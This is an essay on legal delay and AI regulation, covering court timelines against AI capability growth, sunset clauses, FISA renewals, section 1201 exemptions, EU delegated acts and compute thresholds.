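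When a court contradicts official guidance, the harm to those who followed it depends on whether the guidance was too strict or too lenient. In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines on pseudonymised data, such as medical records with codes in place of names. The draft treated such data as personal even when held by someone without the key to the codes. That September the CJEU ruled that such data is not always personal for someone without the key. A company that had followed the draft would have been more careful than necessary, which costs money but breaks no law. In contrast, the SCHUFA judgment gave credit agencies duties that the older guidelines on automated decisions had suggested they would not have.

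## Does it matter that courts are slower than AI?

If courts or lawmakers need T months to answer a legal question, and the time horizon of leading AI models doubles every d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in that time. The table gives this factor for three delays, using three of METR's estimates of the doubling time.

| Delay | Length | Growth at a 7-month doubling time | At 4.3 months | At 3.6 months |
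|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the AI Act, from proposal to adoption | 7 months | 2-fold | 3-fold | 4-fold |
| The SCHUFA reference to the CJEU | 26 months | 13-fold | 66-fold | 150-fold |
| A US circuit split that lasts three years | 36 months | 35-fold | 330-fold | 1,000-fold |

While the SCHUFA case was pending, horizons doubled about every seven months, which amounts to 13-fold growth. During a reference of the same length, they would grow 150-fold at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. The longest split that the Supreme Court resolved in Beim and Rader's sample lasted about three years.

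The amendment is the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the Council adopted in June 2026. About seven months is very quick, but it excludes the time before the proposal. The amendment mainly delays the AI Act's high-risk duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls that delay the most consequential change in the first formal set of amendments since lawmakers adopted the Act in June 2024.

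For a split or an amendment that starts now, the last column assumes that the present rate continues, which is a much bolder assumption over three years than over seven months. METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so a 1,000-fold rise would mean a horizon of 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November estimate did not yet show a slowdown.

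Small errors in the doubling time also compound over longer periods. If the doubling time of 3.6 months were off by 10%, which is more than ErnestScribbler found in any variation, the seven-month factor would be between 3.4 and 4.5, but the three-year factor could be between about 550 and 2,200.

A court would have to answer within 3.6 months to keep AI capability from more than doubling while a case is pending. At the CJEU, only the urgent procedure is that fast, and few cases qualify for it. If that growth were enough to make a ruling out of date, ordinary courts would always rule too late.

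### Why the factor does not show how outdated a law is

The factor by which AI time horizons grow during a court case depends only on the case's dates. They grew 13-fold while the SCHUFA case was pending. That figure is the same whether we consider credit-scoring law or murder law, and neither became 13 times more outdated. The factor also needs careful interpretation as a measure of AI progress, because Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty.

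In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) criticises the popular image of law and technology as runners in a race, because it treats the progress of both as measurable. On her account, legal problems arise when a technology lets people do something they could not do before. Some new activities need their own law. Others make it unclear whether an existing rule applies, or cause a rule to cover too much or too little. A rule can also lose its purpose.

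Whether a technology undermines a law has little to do with how advanced the technology is. Barbed wire is simple, but it undermined a group of American statutes. To protect cattle owners' right to use the open range, some states let farmers claim for damage by cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. That kept the range open while fencing was expensive. Once barbed wire made it cheap to fence large areas, farmers could meet the condition, and the statutes no longer kept the range open.

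### What goes out of date

The facts in a court's record often go out of date first. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity depends on where Perplexity's shopping agent runs, which the company could change at any time. The ruling in Kadrey v. Meta concerned models from early 2023. Old facts are the right ones for deciding whether a company owes compensation for what it did in 2023, but a poor basis for deciding what it may do in 2027.

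Some rulings depend more than others on what AI can do at the time. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about GitHub's coding tool applies to weak and strong models alike, but a finding that AI-written books do not harm novelists' sales could be wrong within a year.

Legal categories become outdated when something new doesn't fit clearly into any of them. Bennett Moses gives the example of the word "mother". Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was always its genetic mother too, so a rule giving custody to the "mother" was clear. Now these can be two different women. She draws on the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued that no definition can rule out every future doubt, because a case that nobody imagined can always arise. A legislator who bans vehicles from a park can prevent some disputes by specifying whether bicycles count, but even the most careful legislator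 in 1800 would have seen no reason to define "mother".

Numbers written into a law become outdated when the scale of the activity it regulates changes. The damages that Congress set in 1988 with video rental shops in mind can run to billions of dollars against a popular website. AI laws that apply above a set amount of training computation face a similar problem.

Legal remedies can also become outdated. Bennett Moses cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to compensate copyright owners for digital copying. Congress wrote it with digital tapes in mind, so owners received nothing under the Act for the far greater volume of copying that people later did over the internet. A court order can also come after the company it targets has closed. ROSS closed more than five years before the appeals court ruled against it.

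A payment can become much less of a burden if the defendant grows fast enough. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. That was about a sixth of its annualised revenue at the end of that year, which Wilf-Townsend reports as $9 billion. Three months later, annualised revenue was near $20 billion, and the settlement was about a thirteenth of it.

### Why fraud and negligence last

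Some legal terms have survived centuries of new technology. A person commits fraud by deceiving somebody for gain, whether by letter, by telephone or with a cloned voice. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and courts have applied it to haystacks, lifts and cars. Both terms describe how one person wrongs another without specifying the tools used.

Dickinson argues that defamation works the same way. Courts require that the defendant published the false statement and was at fault, but they have never required that the defendant personally wrote it. An AI developer could therefore be liable if a badly designed chatbot makes false accusations, or if the developer learns of a false accusation and does nothing to stop it. Dickinson cites a 1983 libel case against a telephone company whose directory misprinted a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

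Laws written in general terms last well, but they can be too vague to follow, as Bennett Moses shows with a rule about car brakes. A law that requires anti-lock brakes becomes outdated when somebody invents better ones. A law that requires cars to stop within a set distance on a wet road allows for better brakes, but it would still ban a car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. A duty to "preserve human life" would cover every future vehicle, but it would give a carmaker almost no guidance on what to build. She recommends writing each law in terms of the most general goal that still works in practice, which for brakes is fairly specific.

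Even when a legal term lasts, how it applies can remain unsettled. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another car, and nobody can trace the error to a particular design choice. Dickinson lists several ways for courts to respond. They could deny compensation because the victim cannot prove fault. They could presume carelessness and make the manufacturer disprove it, or hold the manufacturer liable regardless of fault. They could also adopt a test proposed by law professor Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the people and AI systems doing the same task.

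Diamantis's test would become stricter as AI improved, without being amended. However, these options give opposite answers in the same case, and a manufacturer cannot know which a court will choose. The word "negligence" will not go out of date, but its meaning for self-driving cars could take as long to settle as a new statute would.

### How delay can decide a case

In May 2026 Wilf-Townsend argued that slow courts make one outcome more likely, because the world changes while a case is pending. Since the first copyright suits against AI developers, companies have built AI into their businesses and investors have put in enormous sums. Wilf-Townsend calculates that the planned 2026 AI capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would rank 25th among the world's economies, between Sweden and Argentina.

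Many of the open questions have respectable arguments on both sides, so a judge could rule either way, but few judges would choose a ruling that might wreck an industry. In late 2022 a court could have held that developers need permission to train on copyrighted work, and the developers might have changed their methods fairly cheaply. Wilf-Townsend thinks a judge will now find it very difficult to rule that way. He criticises the delay even though it helps the developers, who he hopes will win on fair use.

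Courts face a version of the Collingridge dilemma, because judges learn more about a technology by waiting but become less free to act on what they learn. Chhabria's warning that training on copyrighted work without permission would often be illegal shows that some judges are still willing to consider ruling against AI companies. A judge could do so without shutting down the industry, for example by awarding damages for past copying and letting the two sides negotiate licences. Large investments in AI may therefore affect what a court orders more than whether it finds a violation.

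Delay can hurt the company with the new product as well as help it. In health care, Wilf-Townsend writes, companies considering AI tools cannot tell how much liability they would face, so for some uses the rational decision may be to wait. In another example, the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company quickly won a court order against the label. If the judge had refused the order and the case had taken three years, Anthropic would have suffered the damage for all three years. Wilf-Townsend concludes that nobody can tell in advance who will benefit from slow courts.

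### The case for not chasing technology

Dickinson had argued the opposite four months earlier, in January 2026, writing that however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it". He accepts that new inventions sometimes need new law, but thinks courts usually only have to work out how existing law applies. In his view, legislators who act early know too little about the technology, and large companies have the most influence over the resulting laws.

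Early laws on lifts are one of his examples. Courts dealt with accidents under the ordinary duty of care, but legislatures also passed a great many detailed rules. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute. New York barred women from the job before seven in the morning. A more recent example is a Mississippi law that makes social media companies verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor of the big platforms, withdrew from the state. Mastodon, another small competitor, said it didn't have the means to comply.

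These laws show that special rules can be foolish or favour big companies, but Dickinson does not weigh them against the accidents that better rules prevented. Bennett Moses describes a case in which the general law failed. Nineteenth-century courts held that railway workers accepted the risks of their job, partly because workers were in the best position to avoid accidents. Then power brakes and automatic couplers were invented. Only the railway companies could install them, and they had little reason to because they rarely had to pay for injuries. Of the 94,787 new freight cars in the United States in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress made safety equipment compulsory and stopped companies that lacked it from arguing that their workers had accepted the risk.

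### What the three laws add

Dickinson uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to show how a special law can go wrong. The example supports his argument well, because general law already covered most of the disputes between employers and disloyal staff. But he prefers to let courts adapt the law gradually, and in this case that took them 25 years from the 1996 amendment.

Wilf-Townsend's argument applies here too, though in this case the public benefited. The majority in Van Buren relied partly on how many people the broad reading would have made criminals by 2021. Justice Thomas objected that the way people use computers today does not show what Congress would have found plausible in the 1980s. If the Supreme Court had heard the question in 1990, Van Buren's lawyers could not have pointed to people who used false names on Facebook. The majority relied mainly on the statute's wording, so the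 delay may not have changed the result, but it made the narrow reading much easier to defend.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act is harder for Dickinson to explain. The general law in that field, the judge-made doctrine of contributory liability, took at least as long to settle as the statute, since the Supreme Court left it unclear for 21 years after Grokster. Despite the long dispute over "red flag" knowledge, the statute's safe harbour gave websites a list of steps to follow and far more protection than the older doctrines offered.

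Without a special rule like Article 22, OQ would have had no claim for courts to develop. The bank that refused her a loan had not deceived her or broken a contract, and ordinary law normally lets a lender refuse without giving reasons.

The SCHUFA judgment is also evidence against a strong version of Wilf-Townsend's argument. Lenders had used credit scores for decades, and Germany's highest civil court had accepted the industry's position in 2014, yet the CJEU ruled against the industry. The judges could do this without much disruption, because scoring remains lawful where national law authorises it with safeguards. Courts may find it easier to rule against an established practice if companies would have to change it but not end it.

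### The cost of not knowing

In all three histories, unclear law affected people who never went to court. Journalists who scrape web pages and people who look for security flaws had to consider whether they were committing a federal crime, and credit agencies could not tell until 2025 what they had to explain to a rejected applicant. These problems would have arisen even if AI had stopped improving, because they came from how long the law took to settle.

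Unsettled law is harder on organizations with small legal budgets than on large AI developers. A large developer can keep training its models, pay its lawyers and treat a possible loss as a business expense. Wilf-Townsend sees no obvious sign that the uncertainty over copyright has held developers back. A hospital with a small legal budget may decide not to use a tool that would have helped its patients. Its caution can also protect patients from a harmful tool, but unclear law discourages the hospital from using either kind and doesn't help it tell them apart.

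ROSS was too small to wait for a ruling on fair use. A quicker ruling would probably not have saved the company, because it lost on that question, but would have given other small companies an answer before they built similar tools.

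## Do sunset clauses and fixed reviews keep law current?

An outdated law stays in force until a legislature votes to change it, which often never happens. Congress never voted on Aaron's Law, so the wording of the computer crime law stayed in dispute until the Supreme Court interpreted it. A sunset clause reverses this default by making a law, or part of one, expire on a set date. The law's supporters then have to win a new vote to keep it, while its opponents only have to block one. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that this "flips the burden of proof", because a rule must earn its renewal with evidence. But a rule can be renewed without evidence, and the longest-running American examples include many routine renewals.

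### What ends, and what stays

Lawmakers attach deadlines to different things, and the difference matters most when nobody acts in time.

| Design | Example | If nobody acts by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A whole law expires | Utah's AI law of 2024 | The law ends |
| One power expires | Section 702, a US surveillance power | The power ends, but the law around it stays |
| An exemption expires | Exemptions from the US ban on breaking digital locks | The ban applies in full again |
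| Officials must review a law | Article 112 of the EU's AI Act | The law continues unchanged |

A required review puts little pressure on a legislature, because the law stays in force even if nobody reads the review. When an exemption expires, the law becomes stricter, so the people who rely on the exemption have to organise to keep it.

### The case for temporary law

Putting expiry dates on laws is an old idea. In the *Federalist Papers*, Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would force Congress to debate the army again and vote in public. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, describes this history and asks what difference an expiry date makes, since legislatures can repeal permanent laws and renew temporary ones.

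Gersen compares permanent and temporary laws by the effort it takes to get them through a legislature. Supporters of a permanent law must work hard to pass it, then less hard to fend off attempts at repeal. A short temporary law usually meets less resistance at first, and its opponents have little reason to seek repeal when they can wait for it to expire, but its supporters must then work to pass it again. Gersen finds that either kind can take more effort in total. An expiry date more clearly affects who decides, because it gives part of the decision to a later legislature.

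That later legislature should know more than the first one did, and if the law was a response to an attack or a scandal, the alarm may have faded. Gersen therefore favours temporary laws where the first attempt is likely to be wrong, as with newly recognised risks. Where the first attempt is likely to be right, an expiry date mostly adds work and the risk of losing a good law.

Lawyers often object that temporary laws make it hard to know what the rules will be. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), Ranchordas replies that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep laws in line with society, which makes them more certain in the long run. In *The Innovation State* (2015), Ranchordas recommends sunset clauses, sunrise clauses and experimental regulations for fast-moving technologies. A sunrise clause delays when a rule takes effect. An experimental regulation applies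 a rule for a limited time, often in one place or to one group, and then evaluates it. For example, a city could try new rules for holiday lets in half its districts and compare complaints after two years, a comparison that an expiry date alone does not provide.

Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Earlier American experience supports this view. From 1976, about half the states passed laws that would close government agencies unless a periodic review justified keeping them. Gersen reports that the reviews took a lot of work, seemed to produce few benefits and soon fell out of favour.

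### Digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD or the software lock on a tractor. The ban is permanent, but because it could also block lawful uses, Congress told the Librarian of Congress to consider exemptions every three years, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. Each exemption lasts three years.

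The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) describes the procedure. Anyone can petition for a new exemption. The Office sorts the petitions into classes and takes three rounds of written comments, first from supporters, then from opponents, then replies from supporters. It may question both sides at hearings before making a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who issues the final rule. Supporters must show that the ban on circumvention is hurting non-infringing uses, or probably will in the next three years.

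People who wanted to keep an exemption used to have to argue for it from scratch in every round. Since the round that ended in 2018, they have been able to file a short petition with a sworn statement that nothing important has changed. One or two paragraphs of explanation are usually enough. An opponent can stop the renewal only with "meaningful opposition", defined as evidence of new developments that make the old record unreliable. A new court ruling or business model might qualify, but an argument that the exemption was always a bad idea would not. An exemption still expires by default, but once somebody files the short petition, the burden in practice falls on whoever wants it to end.

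According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office received 43 renewal petitions in the current round and plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption drew meaningful opposition, so it will go through the full procedure along with the requests for new or broader exemptions, which together form ten classes. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026 and the last on 22 March 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

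A high renewal rate is consistent with a working system. Farmers still need to repair their tractors after three years, and the short petition spares small groups from paying lawyers to prove that need again. But some renewals involve very little checking. In 2023 the Office noted that petitioners for one exemption had filed much the same statement in successive rounds, reporting that a professor was still working on a series of e-books but giving no details of her progress.

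The three-year review also covers only part of section 1201. Congress left out the ban on tools for breaking locks, so only Congress can change that ban. The Librarian can allow people to break a lock but cannot allow anyone to sell them a tool for doing it. The farmer may therefore have permission to unlock the tractor but no lawful way to buy the software.

In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. They feared that getting around a model's safeguards might count as breaking a digital lock. The Copyright Office refused, and one of its officials said the refusal was not a judgment on the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Some researchers were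 still pleased because the final rule clarified that common techniques for this research do not violate section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

They got this answer about 16 months after the round opened, roughly as long as the CJEU takes to answer a question. They got it without a lawsuit, which is an advantage of a fixed review. But the answer was a government office's reading of the law, and a court could disagree. Researchers whose methods do involve breaking a lock still have no exemption for AI research, and their next chance to get one is in October 2027.

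### Surveillance powers

Congress has put expiry dates on several surveillance powers. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let investigators demand "any tangible thing" in terrorism and foreign intelligence cases. It was originally due to expire at the end of 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions between then and 2019. Four lasted three months or less, which suggests that Congress was giving itself more time to negotiate.

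In 2013, leaks by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Deadlines had already made Congress vote on the power, and it had extended it six times, but the public could not object to a practice it had never heard of. At the next deadline, in June 2015, the power lapsed for a day before Congress renewed it with new limits. The intelligence agencies reported no disruption from the lapse, according to the EFF.

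In March 2020 the House passed another renewal with modest reforms, but EFF reports that the two chambers could not agree in time, and the section 215 power lapsed again. The lapse brought back the text from before the Patriot Act instead of updating the law. Liu explains that investigators could once more demand records from only four kinds of business: transport carriers such as airlines, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies. They could still use the newer powers in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

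Since 2008, Section 702 has let agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect Americans' messages to those targets, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. Congress renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal wrote the FBI's own approval procedures for these searches into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The renewal cannot explain the whole fall, since the FBI had adopted the procedures before Congress enacted them. But the approaching renewal deadline gave the bureau a good reason to improve its record.

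The 2024 renewal ran out after two years, in April 2026. Guariglia's *Keep Pushing* (2026) describes how lawmakers who wanted a warrant requirement held out, and Congress extended the power by only ten days. A later extension lasted until 12 June. By then the bargaining involved much more than surveillance. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames President Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that could not pass. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats opposed an extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. According to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), another temporary extension failed after members of both parties opposed it.

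Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but the surveillance has continued. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that court orders already in force remain valid until they expire, and a court reportedly approved a one-year order in March. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). After that, the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target.

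Congress had not restored the power by early December. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to restore it through the annual defence bill before a Democratic majority that would probably want reforms takes over. Gersen's account would predict this struggle, because an expiry date can leave a decision to a later majority, which gives the current majority a reason to decide early.

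### AI laws

Utah's AI law took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire after a year. It required businesses to tell customers who asked that they were dealing with generative AI, and licensed professionals such as doctors had to disclose it without being asked. In March 2025 lawmakers extended the law to July 2027 and narrowed it, so that professionals had to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions. The deadline produced a quick correction, as the theory predicts. But a year is too short to learn much from enforcement, so the changes probably came more from complaints and second thoughts than from the law's results.

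Colorado's AI law had no expiry date, and lawmakers still rewrote it sooner than most sunset clauses would have required. Under the law, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, companies had to use "reasonable care" to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. The law was due to apply from February 2026, and Polis urged lawmakers to improve it first. In August 2025 they postponed it to the end of June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, due to apply from January 2027.

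In Colorado, the approaching start date led lawmakers to reconsider the law, as a sunset clause would have, because companies lobby hardest just before a law begins to cost them money. The same thing happened with the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. Revising a law at that point has a serious weakness, because Gersen's best argument for a second decision is that lawmakers will have learned from the first, and nobody can learn how a law works before it applies. Colorado's lawmakers knew what companies expected the law to cost, but had no evidence of whether it would reduce discrimination.

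Dickinson and Frazier want laws to take effect only when certain conditions are met, such as the regulator having the expertise to enforce them. They also want laws to require a review of their effects, using measures of success chosen in advance. They doubt that American legislators will do much of this, because voters reward visible action more than patience.

As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. At METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, the time horizons of leading AI models would grow about sevenfold between annual reviews and 2,300-fold between full reports. The annual review suits the pace of AI progress better, but it covers only the lists. Lawmakers amended the Act through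 the Digital Omnibus three years before the first full report was due.

### What can go wrong when a law expires

Expiry can remove protection that people still need. If Utah's law had lapsed in 2025, customers would have lost the right to know whether they were talking to a machine, without the law's opponents having to persuade anyone that they should. Section 702 shows that even a law with influential supporters in both parties can lapse. The harm may take a while to appear. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can keep influencing behaviour after it ends, where compliance never depended on enforcement. A company that has already built an AI label into its website may leave it there, but new companies would have less reason to add one.

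A short term can also discourage companies from spending money on compliance. Suppose a system for checking AI decisions saves a company v in each year the law applies, and the company values next year's savings at a fraction δ of this year's. Under a permanent law, the system is worth v / (1 − δ). Under a law that lasts n years, it is worth a fraction 1 − δ^n of that. If δ is 0.9 and the law lasts three years, the system is worth 27% of what it would be under a permanent law, and many systems would not be worth building. Gersen uses the same kind of sum to calculate what a law is worth to an interest group.

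The share rises if the company expects lawmakers to renew the law. If the chance of renewal is r each time, the share is (1 − δ^n) / (1 − rδ^n). A 90% chance of renewal raises it from 27% to 79%. So the objection is weak for laws that lawmakers almost always renew, but a sunset clause also does little to make anyone reconsider those laws. The more lawmakers reassure companies that they will renew a law, the less open they can be to letting it expire.

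A law may expire before courts have interpreted it, which is the problem most relevant to settling time. This nearly happened with section 215. The government's phone records programme depended on the word "relevant", which Congress had added to the section in its first major renewal. About nine years later, in May 2015, the Second Circuit became the first appeals court to hold that the word did not cover bulk collection. It declined to stop the programme, partly because the section was due to expire within weeks. The Ninth Circuit also found the programme unlawful in September 2020, almost six months after section 215 had lapsed for the second time.

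When a legislature re-enacts a law in the same words, American courts usually presume that it accepts their settled meaning, so earlier rulings remain useful. Those rulings become much less useful if lawmakers change the words at each renewal, as Utah's did.

Expiry can raise new legal questions. A forerunner of section 702 expired in 2008 while the surveillance court was considering a government request to make a communications company obey an order issued under that law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court first had to decide whether it still had power over such orders, and it held that it did, based on the expired law's transition clause.

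A federal case that goes through trial and appeal typically takes about four years. A sunset term of five or six years would therefore leave time for one appellate ruling before lawmakers had to decide on renewal, if somebody sued early. Utah's lawmakers chose a term of one year, then one of a little over two years.

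## Can delegated acts and agency rules keep up?

A sunset clause sends a law back to the legislature. A legislature can instead delegate updates to parts of the law, usually to a government department or regulator that can act faster. EU lawmakers did this with one of the most important thresholds in the AI Act, the amount of computation above which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale. The European Commission could change that threshold about four months after publishing a draft. By early December 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force, the Commission had apparently not used this power or any of the Act's similar ones.

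### How a delegated act works

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets lawmakers give the Commission a limited power to change the text of their laws. Such a change, called a delegated act, goes through five steps.

1. Parliament and the Council pass a law that lets the Commission supplement or amend parts of it. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power, which can cover only "non-essential elements".
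2. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from the member states. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
3. The Commission adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council.
4. Parliament and the Council each have a set period in which to object. Under the AI Act they have three months and can add another three.
5. If neither objects, the act takes effect and binds courts, unlike guidelines.

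Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot amend it. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, so absent members in effect vote for the Commission. The Council needs a qualified majority of governments. If a law allows it, as the AI Act does, either body can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

Delegated acts can change only the non-essential elements of a law, which keeps political choices with the legislature. In 2012 the CJEU annulled rules on border patrols at sea that the Council had adopted under a similar, older procedure. The rules gave border guards powers over people on intercepted ships, and the court held that only the legislature could make that kind of choice.

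### What the AI Act hands over

Article 97 of the AI Act gives the Commission its delegated powers for five years from 1 August 2024. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the first period ends. This is almost the opposite of a sunset clause, which would end the powers unless lawmakers renewed them.

Article 7 lets the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses, which has eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission can add a use within one of these areas if the use is at least as risky as those already listed. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, but it cannot add a ninth area or change the Act's bans.

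Suppose the Commission wanted to add software that landlords use to screen tenants. The eight areas include access to "essential private services" but not housing. Landlords could argue that renting out a flat is not such a service, and the CJEU might have to decide whether the Commission had the power to add the software.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the computation threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't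 committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

The procedure usually takes longer than its legal minimum. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, the Commission published a draft delegated act on researchers' access to platform data on 29 October 2024. It adopted the act in July 2025, and the act took effect on 29 October 2025, a year after the draft. An act that changes only one number should need less drafting. But at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizons of leading AI models would roughly double even if the procedure took only the four-month minimum.

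### Two compute thresholds

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and a compute threshold is a cutoff for that number. The EU set its threshold at 10^25, or ten trillion trillion. California set one ten times as high in its 2025 law on advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's RAISE Act uses the same number as California.

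| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Main duties above it | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Publish a report on each new model; more duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | From January 2027, safety and reporting duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
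| Who can change it | The Commission, by delegated act | The legislature, on a department's advice | The legislature, though a state office can write rules under the Act |

Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before they start training, so regulators can apply a compute threshold before there is a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that regulators should examine more closely. It also advises regulators to update the threshold and add other measures over time.

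The EU's threshold works more like such a filter than California's does. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, passing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption, and a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as systemic if it is equally capable. California's definition doesn't allow for either.

### Frontier models below the threshold

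On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, and that public estimates of how much computation Claude models used have typically been too high.

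The total includes reinforcement learning, the stage after a model's initial training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. California's definition also counts that stage, so models under 10^26 on Anthropic's count are probably not "frontier models" under California law, however capable they are.

Anthropic is probably still covered. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with the strongest Claude models having used more than 10^26 operations. Training a single model above that threshold makes a company a "frontier developer" in California. But the National Law Review explains that the reporting duty applies to each frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to publish a report for a model below the threshold. It publishes safety reports on its models anyway.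 The gap matters more for a developer that would rather not publish them, and a developer that never trains a model above 10^26 operations is not covered at all.

When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it called the threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

Many of these models exceed the EU's lower threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is at half of California's threshold but five times the EU's. If a model with systemic risk used fewer than 10^25 operations, the Commission could still classify it individually.

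### Should the number go up or down?

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with C operations, and better methods divide the computation needed for it by g every year. After t years, a developer needs only C / g^t operations, which falls below a threshold T after ln(C / T) / ln g years. If C is 3 × 10^26 and g is three, that takes one year for California's threshold and a little over three for the EU's. To keep covering models with that ability, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold repeatedly.

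But a fixed threshold also catches more models as developers spend more on training. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would catch a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. If developers use less computation than outsiders think, as Kaplan says Anthropic does, the first two forecasts may be too high. But the research organisation Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators must either raise a fixed threshold over time or cope with a large number of models.

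David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to a proposed American cutoff of 10^25 operations for this reason. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, 100 times the cutoff, and fears that the rules would burden smaller developers. Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure implied that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times the cutoff, and possibly fell below it. The burden on small companies is still a fair objection, but a revenue test like California's could reduce it without raising the cutoff.

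Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the law's purpose. It needs to rise if the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced developers, and fall if the law is meant to catch every model that could help somebody build a weapon, in which case the law will cover a growing number of developers. The AI Act's instruction to reflect "the state of the art" fits either aim, so the Commission's decision is more political than an update to a technical number might suggest.

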